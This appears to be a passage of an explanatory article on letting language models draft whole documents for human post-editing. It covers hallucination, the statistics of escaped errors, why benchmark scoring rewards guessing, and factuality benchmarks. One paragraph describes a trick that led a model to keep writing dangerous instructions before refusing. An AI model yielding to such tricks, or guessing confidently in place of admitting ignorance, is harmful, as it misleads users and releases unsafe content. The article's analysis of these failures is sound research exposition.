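# Letting a language model draft a whole document and then editing it: hallucination, reasoning limits and the risks of post-editing

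## What is the draft-then-edit workflow, and what can go wrong in it?

In the draft-then-edit workflow, a language model writes a whole document, such as a news article, market report, student essay or legal brief, and a person then corrects it. The person types a request, sometimes adds notes or source material, and soon has a complete draft. Correcting that draft is called post-editing, a term from machine translation. The main alternative is a staged workflow, which splits the job into steps such as gathering sources, outlining, drafting and checking, with a human decision between steps.

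People readily request whole drafts when they are given a writing task. In the two experiments of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 91% and 83% of the participants who had an AI tool requested at least one complete draft, though they did not necessarily use it word for word. In everyday use, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing tasks on that chatbot involve editing, criticising or translating text the user already has. The figures do not conflict, because the first study counted people and the second counted tasks. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of students working with a chatbot, distinguishes draft generation from revision. The distinction matters for accuracy because people usually know where the facts in their own text came from,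 but often don't when they correct a generated draft.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During training, the program predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. To write, the program selects a token using the probabilities it has computed, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A 2,000-word article takes a few thousand of these steps.

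Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, give the standard formula for a text of T tokens:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens come from the user's request, any documents the user supplied, and everything the model has written so far. So if the model writes a wrong date in the second paragraph, that date is part of its input when it writes the ninth.

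Researchers call token-by-token generation autoregressive. Bertolani and colleagues point out that it makes earlier choices difficult to revisit, and the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) lists the inability to revise earlier decisions in light of later ones among its basic limits. A user can tell the model to reread its draft and produce a better one, but the model also generates the second version token by token. Diffusion language models, a newer design, start from masked or scrambled text and refine many positions at once over repeated passes. Most language models are still autoregressive.

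A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet. The concept "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that would end in that word. When researchers suppressed the concept, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended in "green". The study also found that once Claude had begun a sentence, internal features that favour grammar and consistency pushed it to finish, even when it should have refused. It refused only in the next sentence. That case involved a trick to extract dangerous instructions, so it is not direct evidence about factual mistakes, but the same features may well push a model to finish a sentence that is heading towards a wrong name.

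### Claims and errors

Suppose a town council wants a briefing on the footbridge at Aldermere and gives the model an engineer's inspection report. The report records corrosion in two of the bridge's eight cables. It recommends repairing the bridge and closing it to cyclists until the work is finished.

| Term | Meaning | Invented sentence from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The smallest statement in a text that a reader can check on its own | "The footbridge opened in 1931." |
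| Hallucination | A statement the model presents as fact that is false or has no basis in its sources | "Ruth Calloway designed the footbridge." (No such engineer existed.) |
| Unsupported claim | A claim that the cited or supplied source does not contain, whether or not it is true | "According to the inspection report, this is the oldest bridge in town." (It is the oldest, but the report does not mention its age.) |
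| Error of commission | Something wrong that is in the text | "The engineer found corrosion in three of the eight cables." (The report has two.) |
| Error of omission | Something needed that is missing from the text | "The engineer recommended repairs." (True, but the briefing leaves out the closure to cyclists.) |

The categories overlap. The imaginary Ruth Calloway is a hallucination and also an error of commission.

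Counting claims is harder than the table suggests. *VeriFact* (2025), on a system for checking AI-written clinical text against patient records, defines an atomic claim as a phrase or sentence that makes a single assertion and cannot be divided further. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, doubt that there is a clear point at which to stop dividing. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and each of those can be split again, down to "California exists". A checker who splits more finely gets more claims, many of them trivially true, and so finds a lower error rate in the same text. Percentages from studies that split claims differently are therefore not directly comparable.

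A claim must also keep its meaning when it is taken out of its paragraph. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds that he opposes regulation in health care might judge it false, even though the original sentence would still be true.

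*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation it first meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was factually correct. They later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which a reader cannot verify from it. In much current work the word means fluent text that is factually wrong. These definitions can conflict. If a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, a model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer is factually correct but counts as a hallucination by the summarisation standard because it contradicts the passage. Liu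 and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring hallucination has to state what counts as the truth, and they would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. A separate term for unsupported claims is also useful, because an editor can establish that a source lacks a statement without knowing whether the statement is true.

Omissions are harder to catch when the editor has only the draft. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, notes that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database, but nothing in a brief points to a controlling precedent that it omits. The only way to find that precedent is to redo the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such errors even in principle. That is true when the editor has only the draft, but it is somewhat too strong for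 a case like the footbridge, where the council can compare the draft with the inspection report.

### Post-editing, with and without a source text

In translation, the editor has the source text as well as the draft. People proposed correcting machine output before any translation program worked. Hutchins (1997), in *Looking back to 1952*, traces the first proposals for human editing before and after machine translation to Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, in early 1950. At the time, researchers expected computers only to replace words one by one, so someone would have to turn the result into readable prose.

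In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, a survey of the young field, Bar-Hillel (1951) uses the terms "pre-editor" and "post-editor". The pre-editor would know the source language and the post-editor the target language. A 25-word German sentence with two English equivalents for each word yields tens of millions of word-for-word candidates, so choosing among them looked hopeless at first. Bar-Hillel argued that the task became rather easy once a machine had sorted out the grammar and word order, and believed that the post-editor need not understand the source language.

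Hutchins calls that last belief mistaken, because good post-editing requires someone who can check the original for the author's meaning. Bar-Hillel had warned at the 1952 conference that some literal translations of idioms would "make sense but the wrong sense", and that the post-editor would be unable to discover this. Hutchins adds that this has proved less of a threat in practice than people imagined. But that experience comes from translation, where a competent editor can look at the original.

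Post-editing became a practical occupation in the 1980s, when translation systems grew good enough for real use. O'Brien's *Post-editing* describes an editor, typically a trained translator, who compares the source text with the raw machine output and corrects errors, including omissions and unwanted additions. ISO (2017), the international standards body, distinguishes light post-editing, which is meant only to make the text comprehensible, from full post-editing, which is meant to make it comparable to human translation. Its standard also specifies that post-editing involves three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version.

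The term "post-editing" has since spread to drafts by language models. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, use it for people editing generated wedding vows, apologies and other personal texts. The 81 participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own styles, but the results were still closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote unaided. Even so, participants tended to find the edited texts representative of themselves. The study concerned style rather than facts, since the participants had supplied the details, but it suggests that an editor's satisfaction may be a poor measure of how thoroughly they have reworked a draft.

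In *ISO 18587*, Crossley explains that the group revising the ISO standard wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to cover generative AI. The draft that the German standards institute DIN (2026) opened to public comment in September 2026 has the new phrase in its title. It is still a standard for translation, though, and its procedure relies on a source text to check the output against, which original writing doesn't have.

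Someone editing a machine translation can check every sentence against the source text. If the machine has turned "two cables" into "three cables", or left out a sentence, the editor can find the error by comparing the two texts. The editor of a generated article may have only the draft, and must then find out what evidence exists for each claim and obtain it before making a similar comparison. Citations in the draft shorten the search, provided the cited works exist and contain what the draft attributes to them.

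Having a source to check the draft against does not guarantee a correct result. Audio description tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, so an editor can compare the draft with the video. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that even with good AI drafts, novice editors could miss subtle inaccuracies or stay anchored to the draft's wording.

### Proofreading, editing and fact-checking

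"Correcting the draft" can mean three jobs. Proofreading fixes errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation, and makes names consistent. Editing examines whether the points in the argument follow from one another, whether their order makes sense, and whether the conclusion goes further than the reasons for it. Fact-checking compares the claims with evidence. In the usual procedure, as Metropolitansky and Larson describe it, the checker extracts the individual claims, looks for relevant evidence and judges each claim separately.

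The sentence about three corroded cables passes the first two checks. Its grammar is correct, and it fits an argument for repairs, perhaps better than the true number would. An editor might catch the error if another page of the briefing had the right figure, but a draft that repeats the wrong figure throughout is consistent. The editor can confirm the number only by checking the inspection report. Because language models write fluently, a generated draft needs little proofreading, and someone who reads it once and smooths some phrases may feel that they have checked it even though they haven't opened a single source.

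### How many errors escape: an illustration

Simple arithmetic shows how much the workflow depends on the editor. Let n be the number of claims in a draft, e the share of them that are wrong, and d the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that the editor finds and repairs. The draft contains n·e errors on average, and n·e·(1−d) of them, the escaped errors, remain in the finished document. If e counts every claim that the evidence doesn't support, then 1−e is the draft's factual precision.

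To use illustrative numbers, a draft with 120 claims and an error rate of 3% would have 3.6 errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance that all 120 claims are right is 0.97¹²⁰, or about 2.6%. If an editor catches each error with probability d, the chance of a document with no errors becomes (1 − e(1−d))ⁿ, where e is the error rate and n is the number of claims.

| Catch rate d | Escaped errors, on average | Chance of a clean document |
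|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 70% |
| 97% | 0.1 | 90% |

An editor who finds half of the errors still hands over a faulty document about five times in six. For a 90% chance of handing over a clean one, the editor would need to catch about 97% of the errors. If each pass caught half of the remaining errors, that would take five passes. This estimate is optimistic, because an editor who accepted a plausible figure on the first pass, having no evidence against it, will probably accept it on the fifth.

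Williams separates three dimensions of failure: how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. The rates e and d correspond to the first and last, but the formula leaves out severity, so a misspelt street name and an invented court ruling each count as one error. It also leaves out omissions, because n covers only claims that are in the text. The later evidence on error rates in long texts, and on whether cited sources contain the claims attached to them, bears on e, while experiments with human editors and tests of checking software bear on d.

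The assumption that errors are independent is the most doubtful, given how models write. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which earlier errors add to the error made at the current step. If the output had to match a target text token for token, a single wrong token would make it fail. Under a looser standard that allows different wording, the harm begins when the text has taken on a meaning from which the model can no longer reach the right one. By that reasoning, an odd word choice does little damage, but a wrong premise can undermine whatever the model builds on it.

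Errors would then come in clusters. Suppose the 120 claims form 40 groups of three, and each group has a 3% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The average is still 3.6 errors per draft, but about 30% of drafts contain no errors before editing, and every other draft contains at least three. Clusters may help an editor, because finding one mistake can lead to related ones. They may also mislead an editor, because three false statements that agree seem to confirm each other. The later evidence on text length and long chains of reasoning is relevant to how closely real drafts fit this pattern.

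## Why do language models state things that are false or unsupported?

Many of the errors in a generated draft come from the way developers build language models, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and give useful answers, and they compare versions by their scores on standard tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if all the training text were true, and that the standard tests then reward guessing. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

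In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew the answer. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### How true training text can lead to false statements

The statistical argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. The judge accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise rejects it. To test the judge, make half of the test statements true ones, as they occur in real text, and the other half false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the judge does badly on this test, the model must also write many false statements:

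err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The share of the model's own statements that are false |
| err_iiv | The share of test statements that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| V/E | The number of plausible valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones |
| δ | The calibration gap: how far the share of real text that the judge accepts differs from the share of the model's output that it accepts |

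Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. Suppose also that a model has learned 80 of the birthdays, and that it mentions the other 20 people's birthdays just as often but gives each of the 365 dates equal probability.

The threshold in the proof is 1/E, here 1 in 36,400. Each date for an unknown birthday has a probability of 1 in 36,500, just below the threshold, so the judge accepts only the 80 known birthdays. It wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements, and since true statements make up half the test, err_iiv is 10%. The calibration gap is zero because the judge accepts 80% of both real text and the model's output. The formula gives 20% − 0.3% − 0, so at least 19.7% of the model's statements must be false. Direct counting gives almost the same result,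 19.9%, because the model writes about an unknown birthday 20% of the time and gets it wrong 364 times out of 365.

The formula includes a factor of 2 because true and false statements each make up half of the test. The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a yes-or-no question it is large, so the formula may not guarantee any errors.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model could predict real text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements the judge accepts, further training would make that change. A model with a small δ has to put the probability that belongs to the 20 missing birthdays on some statements, and nearly all the available ones are false. The proof applies to any program that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

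### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from another's. The number of such facts a model lacks depends on how much its training text leaves out, which Kalai and colleagues estimate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten birthday notices: four for one person, three for another, and one each for three more people. The last three notices are singletons, meaning that each states a fact that appears exactly once in the sample. Turing's method estimates that 30% of further notices would concern people who are not in the sample. The model may well remember the three birthdays that appeared once, but they indicate how many others were missing from its training text.

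For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and E_min is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest (364 for birthdays). The third term allows for chance in which examples were sampled. With a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration gap, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. So Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once, is an approximation for very large samples. They report that a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship in experiments.

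The theory fits the fact that models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear often in training text. They are much more likely to get wrong a death date from a single obituary or a detail from the notes of a town meeting. The name of the engineer who designed a small town's footbridge is probably just as rare in training text, so a model might well invent a name, such as Ruth Calloway.

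Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain this way. Authors and publishers mention a publication in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often fabricated them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their clearest example of a poor model is letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, partly because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues leave this cause out of their proofs by assuming that the text has no errors.

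The two bounds concern false claims and do not directly cover unsupported claims that happen to be true, such as the one about the oldest bridge in town. A model can easily add something from outside the supplied document without marking it, because it computes its probabilities from everything it has learned as well as from the document.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know", which would remove many of the errors that pretraining leaves. But most standard tests discourage this reply, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Someone with no idea of a person's birthday would score 1/365 of a point on average by guessing at random and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice.

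Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors and a 3 or 4 for one that does not help solve the problem, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers for post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which may add to the pressure to guess.

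SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy did not reflect greater knowledge. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

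### What a penalty for wrong answers does

Some school exams deduct points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models do the same and state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

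points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first row is ordinary grading, where answering always pays. In the last row, even a model that is 80% sure should decline.

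The *Nature* version tested a simple way to reduce errors in four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, to see how scoring affects developers' choices. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But if each error loses a point, Gemini 3 Pro's average score rises from 0.43 to 0.52 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21.

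The experiment also bears on whether a user can simply tell a model to leave out anything it is unsure of. In nearly every case, the models abstained more often as the threshold stated in the prompt rose, but still not often enough. Without the double-answer method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. Such an instruction is worth including in a request for a draft, but it does not make the model's confidence a reliable way to filter out errors.

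### Can abstaining remove the problem?

OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It also argues that even better models will not know everything, because some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The example shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but such a program cannot write an article.

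The example of the 100 birthdays shows how this fits with the first bound. Suppose the model outputs "I don't know" for the 20 people instead of made-up dates. It now makes no false statements, and the judge accepts all of its output but still accepts only 80% of real text. δ therefore rises from zero to 20%, and the bound drops below zero. The proof shows that a model that closely imitates its training text must make errors, but post-training can move the model away from that imitation.

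Other proofs concern a trade-off between validity and range. Kalai and colleagues summarise work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. These results do not set a minimum number of false claims for a briefing on one bridge, or prevent a model from declining to answer.

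The practical objection to abstaining is that models may also decline questions they could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found in a 50-question test that instructions to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. These are older models and the test was small. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reported a more encouraging result from rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. However, its tasks included mathematics problems, which have a definite place for an answer or an "I don't know", so the result may not carry over to drafting a whole document.

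An article has no set place for "I don't know", so a model writing one abstains by leaving a sentence out or making it vaguer. If the reader needed the missing fact, the omission is also an error, and it is harder to catch than a false statement. A draft that marks its gaps ("opening date not found") would avoid this. Kalai and colleagues' theory offers little guidance on how to get such a draft, because it treats a long response as wrong if it contains any falsehood. They acknowledge that counting degrees of error would be natural for long responses, and that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

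Giving a model access to search does not eliminate false or unsupported statements, because ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Errors that remain when a model has good sources are a separate problem.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal signal of whether it can recall the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises the finding, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A familiar name in a question activates the "known entity" features, and the model answers.

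Ferrando and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, including ones that indicate that the model does not recognize a particular athlete or film. By directly changing the strength of these features, they could make the model refuse questions about people it recognized and invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is much stronger evidence that the features play a causal role than a correlation would be.

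But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. It may have seen a local politician's name often enough to recognise it without having learned when the politician took office. If the name alone suppresses the refusal, the model will give a year anyway. The later experiments with Gemma show that the mechanism also does not depend on whether the stored fact is right. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the researcher could still steer its answers through the same mechanism. So far this evidence comes from short questions and from small or older models, and it explains only one of the ways hallucinations arise.

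### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. The original version had 6,000 questions in six domains, which Artificial Analysis generated automatically from academic and industry sources. The company publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

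Correct answers do not appear in the formula. The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. In autumn 2026 it varied enormously among leading models:

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
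| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure dates from November and the others from October. A high rate can go with extensive knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of questions answered correctly. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

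These percentages describe answers to test questions, not the share of false sentences in an article. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate of about 69% is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Which model is better for drafting depends on whether the editor can more easily fill gaps or find false statements. Even the 22% would not carry over to an article, where many sentences are far easier than the test questions, so error rates in long texts have to be measured separately.

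Hallucination rates have fallen considerably. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gave Gemini 3 Pro's rate as 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have since become worse, because version 1.1 of the test, introduced in October, removed questions that had become too easy. The falls suggest that developers could train away much of the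 guessing, as the incentive account would predict.

Companies also use "hallucination" for different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month.

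## How much of a long generated text is wrong, and does length make it worse?

Each question in a test such as SimpleQA has a single fact as its answer, so it is easy to mark. A 500-word article may contain 60 claims, most of them right, and an editor would learn very little from a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on the whole article. Researchers therefore score long texts claim by claim.

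### How researchers score a long text

*FActScore* (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later studies followed, and tested it on generated biographies. The method splits a text into claims, called atomic facts, and checks each one against a knowledge source, here Wikipedia. A text's score is its factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that the source supports. A model's FActScore is its average score over the requests it answers, leaving out any it declines.

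In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, a scoring method that uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe SAFE's steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title.
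3. Discard facts that have nothing to do with the request.
4. Write search queries for each remaining fact, five by default, and run them.
5. Judge whether the results support the fact.

Scoring one response this way took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, is cheaper. It first checks every fact against a Wikipedia page, then rewrites and searches for only the facts the page does not support, using one query for each.

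To see how the scoring works, suppose the draft briefing on the Aldermere footbridge contains this paragraph: "The footbridge opened in 1931 and is the oldest bridge in town. It hangs from eight cables. An engineer found corrosion in three of them and recommended repairs." The checker might have only the inspection report, or also a town history that confirms the first sentence.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Report only | Report and town history |
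|---|---|---|
| The Aldermere footbridge opened in 1931. | Not mentioned | Supported |
| The Aldermere footbridge is the oldest bridge in Aldermere. | Not mentioned | Supported |
| The Aldermere footbridge hangs from eight cables. | Supported | Supported |
| An engineer found corrosion in three of the Aldermere footbridge's cables. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The engineer recommended repairing the Aldermere footbridge. | Supported | Supported |

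The paragraph's factual precision depends on which evidence is used and how unsettled claims are counted. With the report alone, it is two out of five, or 40%. With the town history as well, it is 80%. Some researchers leave out claims that the evidence does not settle, which would raise the score with the report alone to two out of three, or 67%.

Precision also favours texts that contain very little. A briefing that consisted of the sentence about the eight cables would score 100%. Researchers often add a recall measure for this reason. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compare the number of supported claims, S, with a fixed quota, K, and combine the result with precision:

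recall@K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K)

They use a quota of 32 for long responses. With a quota of 8, which suits a single paragraph better, the footbridge paragraph, checked against both sources, has a recall of 50% and an F1 of 62%. The lone sentence about the cables has an F1 of 22%.

This kind of recall is a poor measure of omissions, because any supported claim counts toward the quota. The footbridge paragraph leaves out the closure to cyclists, but adding a sentence about the colour of the railings would raise its recall as much as adding one about the closure.

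### Where the scoring goes wrong

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Real documents often break all three assumptions. In the briefing, for example, the number of corroded cables matters far more than the year the bridge opened.

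Other mistakes come from the choice of evidence. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this as unsupported because the fact is on the film's Wikipedia page, not Flaherty's. If the splitting step produces "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the checker may be unable to identify the film. SAFE deals with both problems, but its relevance filter sometimes removes facts that belong in the score, and its repeated searches often return duplicates or misleading snippets.

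To compare the three methods, Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from generated biographies. FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the facts, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. Even BAFE differed from the majority on about one fact in nine, which is more than the error rate it usually gives for a good model's text. Some of its mistakes cancel out in that rate, because it marks some false claims as true and some true ones as false. Still, an error rate of, say, 5% is best treated as a rough figure, and a small difference between two texts means more when the same method scored both.

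### What recent models score

The largest recent test shows how much a measured error rate depends on the evidence used to check it. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory alone. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were labelled "insufficient" because the Wikipedia article did not settle them. A person checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with about 88% to 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient" ones.

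GPT-5-mini's precision was either 68% or about 98%, depending on how one treats the unsettled claims. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much was true. Many unsettled claims, like the one about Taylor Hackford, may be correct but recorded on some other page. In a follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that they cannot tell rare knowledge from plausible hallucination using the evidence. Unsettled claims make more work for an editor because each needs a further search.

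The share of supported claims also varies with the subject. In a preliminary test of 500 articles with the same model and settings, 89.5% of the claims had support. For subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, 57.6% had support when checked against 133 other reference sites.

OpenAI found much lower error rates for a stronger model on better-known subjects. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published two charts of results on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. These are the rates for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering:

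| Prompts | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The choice of model made an enormous difference. Without browsing, the rates of the seven models on the biographies ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%.

Ordinary use was harder than these prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives separate rates for claims and whole responses:

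| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (an earlier reasoning model) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply about 7.5 claims per response. With 4.5% of claims wrong, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so either most errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses. These responses are much shorter than an article, and a 60-claim draft with the same error rate would have 2.7 errors on average.

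Newer models do better, but their typical error rates are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, so OpenAI warns that the measured error rates are much higher than in normal use.

### More claims, or worse claims?

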